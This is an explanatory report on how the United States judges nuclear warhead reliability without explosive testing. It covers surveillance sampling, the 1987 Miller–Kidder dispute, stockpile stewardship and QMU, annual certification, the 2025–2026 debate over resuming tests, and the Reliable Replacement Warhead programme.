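The formula assumes a very large stock. Inspectors learn slightly more from each warhead they draw from a small stock, so they draw 21 from types with fewer than 500 warheads.

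| Share of warheads with the fault | Chance that 22 draws catch it | Draws needed for a 90% chance | Years at 11 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 99.8% | 9 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 | 4 |
| 2% | 36% | 114 | 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 | 21 |

Missing a fault in 2 percent of warheads does little harm at first, because it lowers reliability by at most two percentage points, but the fault could spread. If an ageing fault reaches a tenth of the stock within a few years, the same sampling will probably find it then, but replacing the bad parts in every warhead may take years more.

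The table also assumes that inspection would reveal the fault in any warhead that has it. Some faults appear only in flight, and the programme flies far fewer than 22 units in two years. Officials told GAO that three flight tests a year for four years gave a 90 percent chance of finding a fault present in 18 percent of the weapons, and that two a year gave the same chance for a fault present in 22 percent. The first figure matches the formula, but for eight flights in four years the formula gives 25 percent, not 22.

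Between 1992 and 1995 the Energy Department flew only three of the twelve planned tests of the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident missile, because Pantex lacked an approved safety study and could not take the weapon apart. Officials told GAO that missing tests affected their confidence in a weapon's assigned reliability but not the assigned figure, and that they could not say how much their confidence changed. On flight tests alone, the zero-failure rule gives a lower bound on reliability of 0.83 after twelve flights without a failure and only 0.46 after three, both at 90 percent confidence. Officials were less worried than these figures suggest, because they also had test results from W88s straight from the factory.

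### Eight hundred findings

*Non-Explosive Nuclear Testing* (Schwartz 1997), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that by the late 1990s the programme had taken apart and tested more than 13,800 weapons of 45 types. The tests led to about 800 findings. About half needed some action, such as a change to the warhead or its production process, or a lower estimate of its yield or reliability. Most findings came within the first few years of a warhead's service.

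A year earlier, GAO had counted about 14,000 weapons tested and about 2,400 findings, three times Schwartz's 800. The two sources probably differed in what they counted as a finding, because GAO's 370 findings that needed action are close to half of Schwartz's total. The rates are low. About one tested weapon in 38 led to a finding that needed action, and about one in 119 led to a retrofit or a major design change.

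Another Sandia study, which Mello summarises, covered some 300 stockpile problems over thirty years. Half had no effect on reliability, and at least another 40 percent had only a slight effect. Fewer than a tenth, or up to 30, were serious enough to cut the probability of achieving the certified yield by 10 percent or more.

Schwartz writes that nearly all the age-related problems were in non-nuclear parts. Mello likewise reports that very few defects of any kind were in the nuclear package. Neither gives a percentage. Johnson, Keller and colleagues, in *Stockpile surveillance*, a history from the weapons laboratories, report problems in both nuclear and non-nuclear parts, and in every type of warhead they expected to be in service in 2000.

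These proportions favour Kidder, but part of the imbalance comes from the method. A warhead has thousands of non-nuclear parts and far fewer nuclear ones. Technicians can test a radar or a battery by switching it on, but they can only look at and measure the nuclear parts. Inspection could reveal the W68's decomposing explosive but not the W80's weakness in the cold, which involved no damaged part. That weakness was in the design, so every warhead had it, and inspecting 2,200 warheads instead of 22 would not have revealed it. The sampling rule depends on how many warheads have a fault, while Miller and Kidder were arguing about faults that inspection might not reveal.

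Miller's figures have the opposite bias. He and his colleagues listed only problems that had involved nuclear tests, so naturally nuclear tests had found most of them. Their 24 problems equal about 6 percent of GAO's 370 findings that needed action, although the two sets overlap only partly. The share of designs affected is much higher, at 15 of 41, because a design is counted if it had even one serious problem in its whole life.

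Schwartz finds that only 12 of 408 American nuclear tests after 1970 were done to find defects in deployed weapons or check that the defects had been corrected. Miller and colleagues would not have accepted this count as the measure of the need for testing, since tests for other purposes sometimes raised doubts about weapons already in service.

*A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed a compromise that would have allowed unlimited tests below one kiloton at a special site and, to maintain reliability, an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons. The stockpile then held 28 designs, so testing each one once would have taken 28 years. That is too seldom to search for unknown faults, but a yearly test could have checked a suspected fault or a rebuilt warhead.

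### Rebuilding old warheads

Kidder's alternative to testing depended on remanufacture, making new copies of proven warheads. Miller and colleagues thought exact copies were impossible because materials vary from batch to batch, suppliers close, and factory workers learn techniques that nobody writes down. In the W68 rebuild, the ingredients of one discontinued material changed after only two years in refrigerated storage, so keeping a reserve would not have solved the problem. The production version of the W84, a cruise-missile warhead, also gave a lower yield than expected only three years after a test certified the development version's yield, and none of the known changes explained the loss.

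Kidder accepted that rebuilders should keep to the original materials, and he wanted the Energy Department to set up a "Readiness Program" to secure supplies before any test ban. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years, called it ridiculous to think the country would ever need substitutes. He argued that the government had always produced its own plutonium and explosives and could do the same for plastics. Mello also cites a Los Alamos experiment in which the laboratory deliberately made a plutonium core outside its specifications and exploded it successfully. The experiment is direct evidence that small differences need not matter, but one success with one kind of deviation is weak support for a general claim.

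Miller and colleagues also thought that scientists who had never run a nuclear test could not judge whether a small change mattered. Mark replied that nobody had testing experience in 1943, when the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, and that very few had it when the hydrogen bomb programme began in 1950. Both of those teams could test their designs, however, so they show that newcomers can learn by testing. This weakens the comparison, because the dispute was about newcomers who could not test.

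A committee that advised the University of California, which managed both design laboratories, had reviewed the secret record earlier in 1987. It agreed with Miller that testing had been necessary to keep confidence from declining. It also found that the laboratories could design more durable warheads if the military gave durability a higher priority, though these would be heavier, larger and lower in yield. Some of the need for testing therefore came from what the military had asked for.

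The National Academies reviewed the dispute about fifteen years later and mostly sided with Kidder. They found that almost all the problems Miller cited either had not required a nuclear test to correct or came from inadequate testing during development. They added that the failures had occurred within three years of a warhead's entry into service, and that the laboratories had never seen a need to explode stockpile weapons periodically as a check. By 1995, according to Mello, even the laboratories' managers agreed that the country could maintain its deterrent without nuclear tests, and Miller later changed his view. Still, in October 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* reprinted the summary of his 1987 report, including its warning that computer calculations might never replace nuclear tests.

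## Certifying American warheads without nuclear explosions since 1992

In March 1992 Miller warned a congressional panel that it would be "imprudent" to accept further limits on nuclear testing, as he recalls in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025). Six months later the United States conducted its last nuclear test. The warheads it deploys are still Cold War designs, and nobody has exploded one in its present, aged state. Since 1993 the Department of Energy has run a stockpile stewardship programme that aims to keep the warheads reliable without nuclear explosions. Miller, who helped to develop the programme and later directed Livermore, now thinks it has worked.

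He also argues that certification has changed less than people suppose. Experts have always certified weapons by judgement, but since 1992 they have mostly had to decide whether an old design still works after its materials have aged and factories have replaced some of its parts, rather than whether a new design would work.

### Evidence without explosions

Experts still use the results of about 1,000 past nuclear tests. Most of those tests measured broad outcomes such as yield. Very little information escapes from inside an exploding warhead, so designers had to work out from calculations why a device had succeeded or failed. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), only a few tests set out to measure the uncertainty in one part of the process.

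Experiments without a nuclear explosion supply newer data. Scientists X-ray test assemblies while conventional explosives compress them, and they run subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat and squeeze tiny capsules of fusion fuel. In December 2022 the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered, a result called ignition.

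Computer simulations connect the old data to the new. Miller says computing power has grown by a factor of ten million over thirty years. His best example of progress is a puzzle from the 1960s, when Livermore's simulations of past tests seemed to show that energy was missing. The laboratories solved it after testing ended, using new theory, better simulations and experiments.

The simulations still need adjusting. In 2009 the National Research Council reviewed the laboratories' methods at the request of Congress. One chapter of its report, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, lists four "knobs", numbers in the computer programs that scientists set so that the results match old tests. Each knob stands in for physics that nobody fully understands. Miller reports that designers once had to reset their programs for different tests of the same family of weapons, and that modern programs match whole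 categories of warhead with little resetting. He concedes that no single approach yet fits every past test.

A match with an old test is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because the people who adjust the program already know the result. The committee noted that even a program that agrees with many past experiments gives no clear measure of its likely error in a new one. Someone has to judge how closely the new case resembles the old ones, and an aged warhead always differs somewhat from those that were tested.

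### Four letters a year

President Clinton announced a yearly warhead certification on 11 August 1995, when he committed the United States to a complete test ban. He said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy told him they could no longer certify a warhead type critical to the deterrent. Congress wrote the yearly assessment into law in 2002. The law assigns it to the heads of the three weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war.

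*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles 2020) describes one annual cycle at Los Alamos. In January the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the warhead programme, sends out instructions. From March to July staff draft and revise a report on each warhead type the laboratory is responsible for. They gather the year's inspection results, flight tests, computer studies and open investigations, and state whether the warhead needs a nuclear test. They do no new experiments or calculations for the report.

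Meanwhile a "red team" with members from all three laboratories challenges the drafts, and four teams from Livermore independently assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. The director signs a letter by 30 September. By law the director must state in it whether any problem calls for a nuclear test, whether a test might be valuable even if unnecessary, and how ready the country is to conduct one. The commander of Strategic Command takes advice from a separate panel and signs a letter by 1 December. The two secretaries send all the letters to the president by 1 February, and the president passes them to Congress by 15 March.

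According to Miller, the assessments have continued to conclude that no nuclear test is technically required. The four letters supporting this conclusion are less independent than they may seem because, as Miller points out, there is "only one set of data", which all the reviewers use. They would all miss a fault that left no trace in those data.

The reviewers also share a background. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* notes that Strategic Command's panel includes retired warhead designers. The committee decided that outsiders could check the laboratories' approach but lacked the expertise to make their own assessment. It preferred to have the laboratories review each other, because they use different computer programs and think differently about the problem. This guards against one laboratory's mistakes, but not against a mistake that both design laboratories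 inherited from the same training.

### How QMU works

In 2001 the laboratories began to develop quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), a common way of expressing how sure they were about a warhead. QMU starts from the ordinary engineering practice of leaving a margin, such as building a bridge to carry 40 tonnes when it needs to carry 20, and also assesses how well both figures are known.

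For example, a hospital might have a diesel generator for power cuts, with an electric starter motor that has to turn the engine before the fuel will ignite.

The engineers first choose a measurable quantity that determines whether this stage succeeds. Here, that quantity is the speed at which the starter turns the engine.

They next estimate the threshold, the speed below which the stage fails, at 120 revolutions per minute. At 119 the engine doesn't start and the hospital has no power. At 180 or 220 the engine starts, and the generator gives the same power at either speed. Analysts call a stage like this a performance gate and the sudden drop at the threshold a cliff. The usual way of handling measurement errors assumes that a small error in an input causes a small error in the result, which is false near a cliff.

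The third step is the margin, M, the distance between the expected value and the threshold. The starter normally turns the engine at 200 revolutions per minute, so

M = 200 − 120 = 80.

Then comes the uncertainty, U. The engineers think that a weak battery might cut the speed by 30, and that a cold engine might raise the threshold by 20. They add the two:

U = 30 + 20 = 50.

Finally, they divide M by U and get 80/50, or 1.6. Even in the worst case they consider credible, the starter reaches 170 and the engine needs 140, so the generator passes.

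Suppose the engineers had measured only fairly new batteries in a warm building. A colleague tries a five-year-old battery in January and concludes that the speed could drop by 70.

| | First estimate | After the winter check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected speed | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold | 120 | 120 |
| Margin, M | 80 | 80 |
| Uncertainty in the speed | 30 | 70 |
| Uncertainty in the threshold | 20 | 20 |
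| Total uncertainty, U | 50 | 90 |
| M/U | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| Lowest credible speed | 170 | 130 |
| Highest credible threshold | 140 | 140 |

The generator now fails the assessment, although the machine, its expected speed and its margin have not changed. It may well start every time the hospital needs it. The engineers have only learned that they had less reason to rely on it than they thought. The W80 warhead's low-temperature nuclear test surprised its designers in a similar way, because their estimate of its behaviour was wrong by far more than they had allowed for.

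The engineers can raise M or lower U, but a change that raises M can also raise U. Suppose they return to the first estimate and fit a new kind of battery that turns the engine at 230, so M rises to 110. If they know the new battery less well and have to allow for a drop of 60 instead of 30, U rises to 80 and M/U falls from 1.6 to about 1.4, so the stronger battery reduces confidence until someone has tested it.

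The method also covers only the gates that somebody has listed. If the fuel has gone bad in the tank, the generator will fail even if the starter spins at 200. For warheads, experts use their judgement to draw up a "watch list" of the events and parts that matter most.

### Why M/U is not a probability

The chance of success at a ratio of 1.6 depends on what the engineers meant by U and on how often large errors occur, so it is not necessarily high. The table is based on the assumption that an error is as likely to help the generator as to hurt it.

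| Meaning of U in the first estimate | Chance that the generator starts |
| --- | --- |
| An absolute limit that no error can exceed | 100% |
| Two standard deviations of a normal distribution | 99.9% |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | 95% |
| A distribution with long tails, in which half of all errors exceed U | 82% |

A long tail means that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The tail represents the chance that something is broken. There are too few data on the nuclear parts of a warhead to tell which row applies.

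The definition of M varies. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) subtract U from the margin before dividing by U, so any ratio above zero passes. They write that a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8 percent assurance if errors follow the bell curve and U is one standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, a ratio of 2 gives 97.7 percent on the more common definition, which the generator example uses.

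The National Academies committee also wanted the laboratories to separate, where possible, random variation among copies of a weapon from gaps in knowledge that apply to every copy. A single M/U ratio does not show which kind of uncertainty it includes. The distinction matters for warheads because gaps in the physics affect every copy of a design, so a second warhead of the same design gives no protection against them.

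There is also no way to combine the ratios from different gates into a figure for the whole weapon. A council of scientists that advises NNSA reported in 2004 that it had seen no method of doing so, "even in principle". Livermore and Los Alamos told GAO that they did not try, and that they wanted the margin to exceed the uncertainty at each gate. In the reliability calculations that war planners use, the nuclear part's factor of 1 is therefore still an expert's statement rather than a number calculated from QMU results.

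### What the reviewers found

In 2004 NNSA asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, whether QMU was consistent and whether the laboratories handled uncertainty properly. Eardley and colleagues, writing for JASON, called QMU highly promising but unfinished. Managers tended to see it as a way of setting priorities. Some designers thought it would replace their judgement, while others thought it could not work without that judgement. A few younger designers feared an endless search for exact answers to badly posed questions.

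For most known failure modes of the warheads the group examined, M/U was between 2 and 10. One part of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratory planned a design change that would raise it and slightly lower the ratio of another part. The laboratory had used QMU to direct money and effort to a specific weakness, which is a practical benefit even if nobody can convert the ratios into probabilities. JASON urged the laboratories to use the same procedure for all weapons to identify every gate and cliff.

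JASON then asked how often the experts were wrong, and proposed dividing the number of nuclear tests that had surprised them by the total number of tests. From informal conversations it guessed about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, and suggested that a historian with no ties to the laboratories do a proper count. The group thought that 2 percent probably overstated the risk, because designers had tested and analysed the modern warheads more carefully than earlier ones. The figure may also understate the risk, because a surprise in the testing era corrected the experts within months, while an error made since 1992 can persist and influence the next judgement.

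JASON was impatient with arguments about faults that nobody has thought of, and wrote that invoking "unknown unknowns" was a way of blocking everything short of renewed testing. It admitted that its own method could not rule out a missed failure mode, and it relied on older designers to pass on what they knew before they retired.

GAO reviewed the programme for a House subcommittee and reported in February 2006. It too found the method promising but at an early stage, and it criticised the management more strongly. From 2001 to 2005 NNSA had spent more than $7 billion on the six scientific programmes that supported QMU and other stewardship work. One planning document set a 2014 date for reducing the main uncertainties, and another set a 2010 date for completing QMU. NNSA had stated that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they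 had measured this. The laboratories' founding paper on the method required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" but did not define the word.

GAO also found that the laboratories applied QMU differently. Livermore started from ways a weapon could fail, and Los Alamos from the stages an explosion must pass through. Livermore calculated a single M/U for an important stage of the W80. Los Alamos preferred not to give one for the W76, partly because it feared that the Defense Department would think the method more exact than it was. Officials at the two design laboratories said that Sandia did not really need QMU, because it could test its non-nuclear parts hundreds of times. Sandia's officials replied that they could not afford enough tests of every part, and could not test any of them in the conditions of a nuclear explosion. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*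 (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) later set out a framework for Sandia's own work.

GAO made five recommendations, including that all three laboratories agree on a common technical approach. NNSA accepted the need for a common approach but objected that QMU was already working and that GAO had given it too little credit. NNSA officials defended some of the differences between the laboratories' methods, arguing that an answer two laboratories reach by different methods gives more confidence than an answer from one.

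The National Research Council's committee reached a similar view in 2009. It judged QMU "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. In the 2007 assessment they had applied it only to the measure they assumed to be most important for each warhead, which was whether the primary, or first stage, releases enough energy to set off the second. At Los Alamos, the analysis of the W88, which was designed with a small margin, led to two changes and closed an investigation that had been open for nine years. Sandia was much further behind, and one of its representatives described it in 2007 as "one percent QMU-ized".

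The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* explains why some of the differences mattered. Livermore reported U as one standard deviation and Los Alamos as two. If the standard deviation in the generator example were 25, Livermore's method would give a ratio of 3.2 and Los Alamos's 1.6 for the same machine. Los Alamos also set the threshold where the weapon still gave 80 percent of its full yield, while Livermore set it where the weapon gave 90 percent. Pentagon officials who compared two warheads by their ratios could therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

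The committee thought different methods were healthy if the laboratories documented and compared them, but it had seen no organised attempt to do so. It also warned against relying blindly on the numbers, because designers who raise one margin might cause another kind of failure that they are not tracking, for example by making a warhead more powerful but less safe in an accident.

### Schneider and Miller

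In September 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, which argues for a strong nuclear force, published a long argument by Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, for resuming nuclear tests. Miller responded two months later, quoting it at length. Both used the history of warhead faults in the 1987 Livermore report that Miller had written with two colleagues.

Schneider argued that more than thirty years without tests had made American warheads less reliable. He wrote that almost nothing enters service until someone has tested the finished product. Even for a dam or a bridge, engineers often test scale models to destruction and build in a large safety margin. He compared stewardship in most cases to putting new aircraft into service "without ever flight testing them".

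Miller replied that the comparison with aircraft is based on a misunderstanding of what nuclear tests did. Engineers fly an aircraft many times in many conditions, but nuclear tests never provided statistical evidence of reliability, as the National Academies had also concluded.

The aircraft comparison is also weak because the deployed warheads belong to designs that the laboratories exploded before 1992. They resemble a type of aircraft that flew a few times decades ago, has stayed in a hangar since, and has had parts replaced. Few people would board it happily, but they would worry about its age and replacement parts, and ground tests can address much of that. Miller compares the warheads to a refurbished Chevrolet from the 1980s. Schneider's aircraft comparison fits a new warhead design much better. Miller acknowledges that the programme is beginning to consider designs that differ in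 some details from tested ones, and he places them somewhere between an untested idea and a repair.

Miller is right that the tests gave no useful reliability percentage, but they did expose faults, as his 1987 report showed. He answers that most of those faults arose early in the development of modern warheads and are very unlikely today, and that simulations now explain many of them. That is reasonable, although it is easier to explain a known failure than to predict a new one.

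Schneider's second charge was that the yearly certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories had acquired "vested interests". Miller described the reviews as extremely intense, with rival teams that had done their own calculations. He acknowledged that the letters prove nothing and that confidence rests on the credibility of the people who sign them. His description is fair, but it does not answer the charge, since a laboratory that depends on the stewardship budget has a reason to report that stewardship works. Miller's career also gives him a stake. But the laboratories had an interest in testing, too, when they defended it in 1987. Miller now proposes a thorough outside review with access to the secret data, which would answer Schneider better than anything either man could publish. He says the last such review took place in 1999.

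They also disagreed about the cost of testing. Schneider claimed that one year's operating cost of the laser fusion facility would pay for enough nuclear testing to assure the stockpile. Miller put that operating cost at about $400 million. He noted that the testing programme cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, which is half of NNSA's present budget for research, testing and engineering. But that programme ran many tests a year, so its cost is a poor guide to the price of the few Schneider had in mind. A few tests would also provide little statistical evidence of reliability. By the zero-failure rule, three successes in three tests of one warhead type would support a lower bound of only 0.37.

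Schneider also blamed the lack of tests for the slowness and cost of the programmes that extend the life of old warheads. Miller agreed that they are slow and costly but blamed the factories. In the 1970s, he recalled, his team designed, built and tested a completely new second stage for a bomb in about four months. He thinks the country lost this speed because its production plants and management declined.

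Miller names three remaining risks: fragile production plants, old designs combined with fading skill at changing them, and overconfidence at the laboratories. He calls overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories, since the people judging the stockpile may not recognize the limits of their knowledge. He argues that Schneider's demonstration tests could make it worse because they would probably succeed. In his view, only a large programme that attempted difficult designs and allowed failures would teach humility, and he considers such a programme neither necessary nor worth its cost.

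Miller concedes to the critics that someone who underestimates the uncertainty, U, gets a reassuring M/U, and that without failures there is little to correct the mistake. His remedies are constant questioning, rival teams, outside review and difficult experiments, such as those in the fusion programme, where scientists do fail. JASON had expected the National Ignition Facility to be trying for ignition by 2010, and the facility achieved it in 2022. The long struggle supports Miller's claim that the laboratories meet problems that humble them, and shows how wrong predictions about extreme physics can be.

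### The order of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, before Miller's reply appeared, Donald Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Defense Department to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Goodman and Mallin, writing for the American Foreign Service Association, note that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a policy plan for a new Republican administration, had recommended nuclear testing. They add that Trump wrongly claimed in the post that the United States has the most nuclear weapons, when Russia has more.

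Some people took the order as a call for nuclear explosions and others as a call for missile flights, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests warheads, and that it does so constantly and in many ways.

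According to Vandenbroeck's *Nuclear Testing*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the president meant tests of delivery systems, not explosions. If so, the order changed little, because the Air Force and Navy already fly unarmed missiles every year. But Trump then told *60 Minutes* that he was responding to secret underground explosions by Russia and China, which suggests he meant explosive tests. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) defended that accusation.

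If "equal basis" means matching the very small explosions that the United States accuses its rivals of conducting, the tests would reveal little about reliability. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States conducted "hydronuclear" experiments with nuclear yields no greater than the energy of four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Miller considers such tests unreasonably expensive for the data they give and thinks well-instrumented subcritical experiments are far more important. A test large enough to check a warhead's performance would be much larger than the alleged explosions.

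American law does not clearly prohibit a return to nuclear explosive testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* quotes the statute, which bans American underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state conducts one, as North Korea has done several times. The federation wants Congress to require proof that a test is technically necessary, which would tie a president's decision to the kind of evidence in the yearly letters.

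The practical obstacles to resuming tests are larger. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), notes that the Biden administration aimed to be able to test within 36 months of a decision, and argues that China would gain the most from a general return to testing. China has conducted less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States, and new ones could help it develop lighter warheads. Experts who spoke to Losey for *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The Kremlin said that Russia would respond in kind.

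This argument does not depend on whether stewardship works, because even if an American test gave the laboratories useful information, rivals with fewer past tests would probably learn more from their own. Schneider would reply that Russia and China are already testing. The dispute would then be about whether they are and how large the explosions are, and the public evidence does not settle either point. Kimball (2025), of the Arms Control Association, proposed that the five oldest nuclear powers hold technical talks on ways to check for very small explosions at their former test sites.

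In 2026 the government's actions mostly followed Wright's reading. Schneider's *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026) was still explaining the order in May, but by the autumn the United States had not exploded a nuclear device and was instead adding to its stewardship tools. A private company broke ground in Albuquerque on a fusion plant that should, by the end of the decade, expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*.

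The United States was also trying to find out what its rivals were doing. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) linked the experiment to suspicions that China hides its tests by "decoupling", or exploding a device in a large cavity that muffles the shock. A week later *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing for visits to each other's nuclear sites. If the visits included the test grounds, inspectors could look for evidence of the explosions that Trump cited as the reason for his order.

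## The Reliable Replacement Warhead: an old tested design or a better untested one

Stockpile stewardship keeps old warheads in service by replacing their parts as they wear out. Between 2004 and 2009 the United States considered replacing the warheads instead. Under the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) programme, the laboratories would design new warheads with larger margins, and the armed forces would deploy them without a nuclear explosive test. The old warheads had a test record, but each refurbishment took them a little further from the versions that the laboratories had tested. The new ones were expected to be more robust but would have no test record.

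The Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) programme grew out of a budget dispute. For fiscal year 2005 the Energy Department asked Congress for $9 million to study new warhead designs. Representative David Hobson, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds nuclear weapons work, thought such studies distracted the laboratories from stewardship, according to *If it Ain't Broke* by Robert Nelson, a critic of the programme. Hobson refused the request and put a similar sum into RRW, which was meant to improve existing weapons and keep their designers busy without producing anything that needed a test. The laboratories soon argued for replacing the warheads altogether.

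The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* describes the competition that followed, in which teams led by Livermore and Los Alamos each designed a warhead, starting in May 2005, to replace some of the W76s on the Navy's Trident missiles. NNSA said both designs met the requirements. In March 2007 it announced that the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments, had chosen Livermore's design, mainly because it was closer to previously tested devices and would be easier to certify without a new test.

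### The government's case

Cold War designers tried to get the highest yield from the lightest warhead, so that a missile could carry more warheads farther. Linton Brooks, who headed NNSA, said the country had therefore designed its warheads "very close to performance cliffs", the points where a small shortfall makes a weapon fail. By 2005 missiles carried fewer warheads, so each could be heavier. Livermore's design would have had about the yield of the W76 and the weight of the W88, a heavier Trident warhead. The extra weight would go into larger performance margins, easier manufacture and devices to stop a thief from using the weapon.

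RRW's supporters conceded that refurbishment was working. They worried that in later decades suppliers would close, skilled workers would retire, and many small differences between original and replacement parts might add up. Brooks expected "increasing uncertainty in the long-term certification of warheads". NNSA also promised that more dependable warheads would let the country keep fewer in reserve, and that simpler ones would need fewer and cheaper factories.

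### Change discipline

Until then, stewardship had followed a rule, often called change discipline, not to alter the nuclear part of a tested warhead unless there was no alternative. JASON had told the government in the 1990s that it could have high confidence in its warheads without testing, assuming it needed no new designs. Nelson recounts that JASON also warned the laboratories against modifying existing warheads, even to improve them, and asked for "greatest care in the form of self-discipline".

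Engineers apply the rule only to the parts they cannot test. They replace old electronics with modern ones but copy the nuclear part as closely as they can. Barry Hannah, who chaired the military and laboratory group overseeing RRW, described this approach in the W76 refurbishment. Where nobody fully understood how the factories had originally made a material, his colleagues repeated the old process as exactly as possible, and they worked hard to restart production of one such material, Fogbank. But they deliberately made a few changes that raised the warhead's margins, to offset any harm from ageing or the new parts.

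Whether many small changes add up to an untested weapon depends partly on how their errors combine. The hospital generator from the explanation of QMU, which compares a margin M with the uncertainty U, had a margin of 80 revolutions per minute and an uncertainty of 50. Suppose mechanics replace small parts one at a time, and each replacement might shift the starter's speed by 5. If all the shifts could go the same way, U grows by 5 each time and equals the margin after six replacements:

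50 + 6 × 5 = 80.

If the shifts are independent, some cancel others, and their squares add instead:

√(50² + n × 5²) = 80, which gives n = 156.

The generator can take 6 changes in the first case and 156 in the second. Brooks's worry is close to the first calculation, which would be right if the changes had a common cause, such as a new factory process that affected many parts in the same way. Neither calculation allows for experiments that measure the effect of a change and so reduce its contribution to U.

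The problem with a new design is uncertainty, because engineers know less about an engine they have never started than about one they have run for years. If the old engine's ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 1.6, a new engine with twice the margin, 160, has a higher ratio only if its uncertainty is below 100.

In 2009 NNSA asked JASON to study this question, including how risk builds up over many changes (JASON 2009). Kristensen and Oelrich, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, quote its finding of "no evidence" that accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads riskier to certify. JASON judged that refurbishment could extend their lives for decades. The study is the best public evidence against Brooks's forecast, but it covers only changes made by then.

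### Nelson's objections

Nelson argued that the programme's name wrongly suggested that existing warheads were unreliable. He quoted Seymour Sack, who had designed most of the first stages in the arsenal: "I don't see any reason you should change those designs." The laboratories could get more margin by changing the tritium gas in existing warheads or renewing it more often, as JASON had suggested in 1995.

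He also doubted that anyone could make a new design cheaply and without tests. If a heavier or differently shaped warhead flew differently, the Pentagon might have to test or redesign the re-entry vehicle. A 1991 report to Congress had estimated that certifying a replacement for the W88 would take at least three or four nuclear tests. Fifteen years later the laboratories were offering to certify a replacement without any. Better computers and larger margins could justify some of that reduction, but the laboratories had to show that they justified eliminating the tests entirely.

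Nelson's political argument was that a new warhead would make a return to testing more likely. The Senate had rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 partly because it doubted that the laboratories could vouch for warheads they had already tested. He thought a later Congress would hardly trust untested ones, and that renewed American testing would help Russia and China more than the United States. The physicist Sidney Drell could not believe that a military commander or a president would "accept an untested weapon if it didn't have a test base". RRW's supporters agreed that a new weapon needed a test base but thought tests of closely related designs provided one.

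One of Nelson's arguments holds only for small losses of yield. He wrote that it hardly matters whether a W76 explodes with 100 kilotons or 90, and that the missile's accuracy and non-nuclear parts limit the weapon's effectiveness far more. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage varies roughly with the cube root of its yield, so losing 10 percent of the yield shortens that distance by less than 4 percent. But the W52 and the W80 lost most of their yield when they failed, and RRW's larger margins were meant to prevent failures of that kind.

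The W52 is also a problem for both sides. Its designers relied on calculations instead of a test, as RRW's designers would have to, but they had made only one change to a weapon they thought they understood, as happens in a refurbishment.

Critics also expected a new warhead to have "birth defects" of the kind engineers had long since removed from the old ones. The National Academies' review of the 1987 dispute supports them because it found that the serious failures had come within three years of a warhead's entry into service. Hannah, although he led the RRW group, gave a similar practical reason for refurbishing the W76 first. If the Navy had waited until 2020 for the new warhead and it had then failed, production of the old one would have stopped years earlier.

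The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* and its other report on the programme describe a third group, which wanted to resume testing. It believed that neither refurbished nor new warheads deserved confidence, because refurbishment gradually changed warheads from the versions that had been tested and the new ones had never been tested at all.

### Could anyone certify it?

The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, part of the 2009 review of QMU, concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a nuclear test if it was close enough to tested ones. It called this plausible for a near copy of the B83, a heavy bomb with generous margins. It also noted that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been tested. That precedent is weak support for RRW, because designers in 1945 could predict yield only to within a factor of two, while the usual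 requirement today is within 10 percent.

The reviewers set several conditions. M/U should be above about 3. The new design should preferably lie between two designs that had worked, rather than beyond them, and any change should lead away from a cliff. The laboratories should also look for failure modes that the old designs did not have, because a new safety feature could create one.

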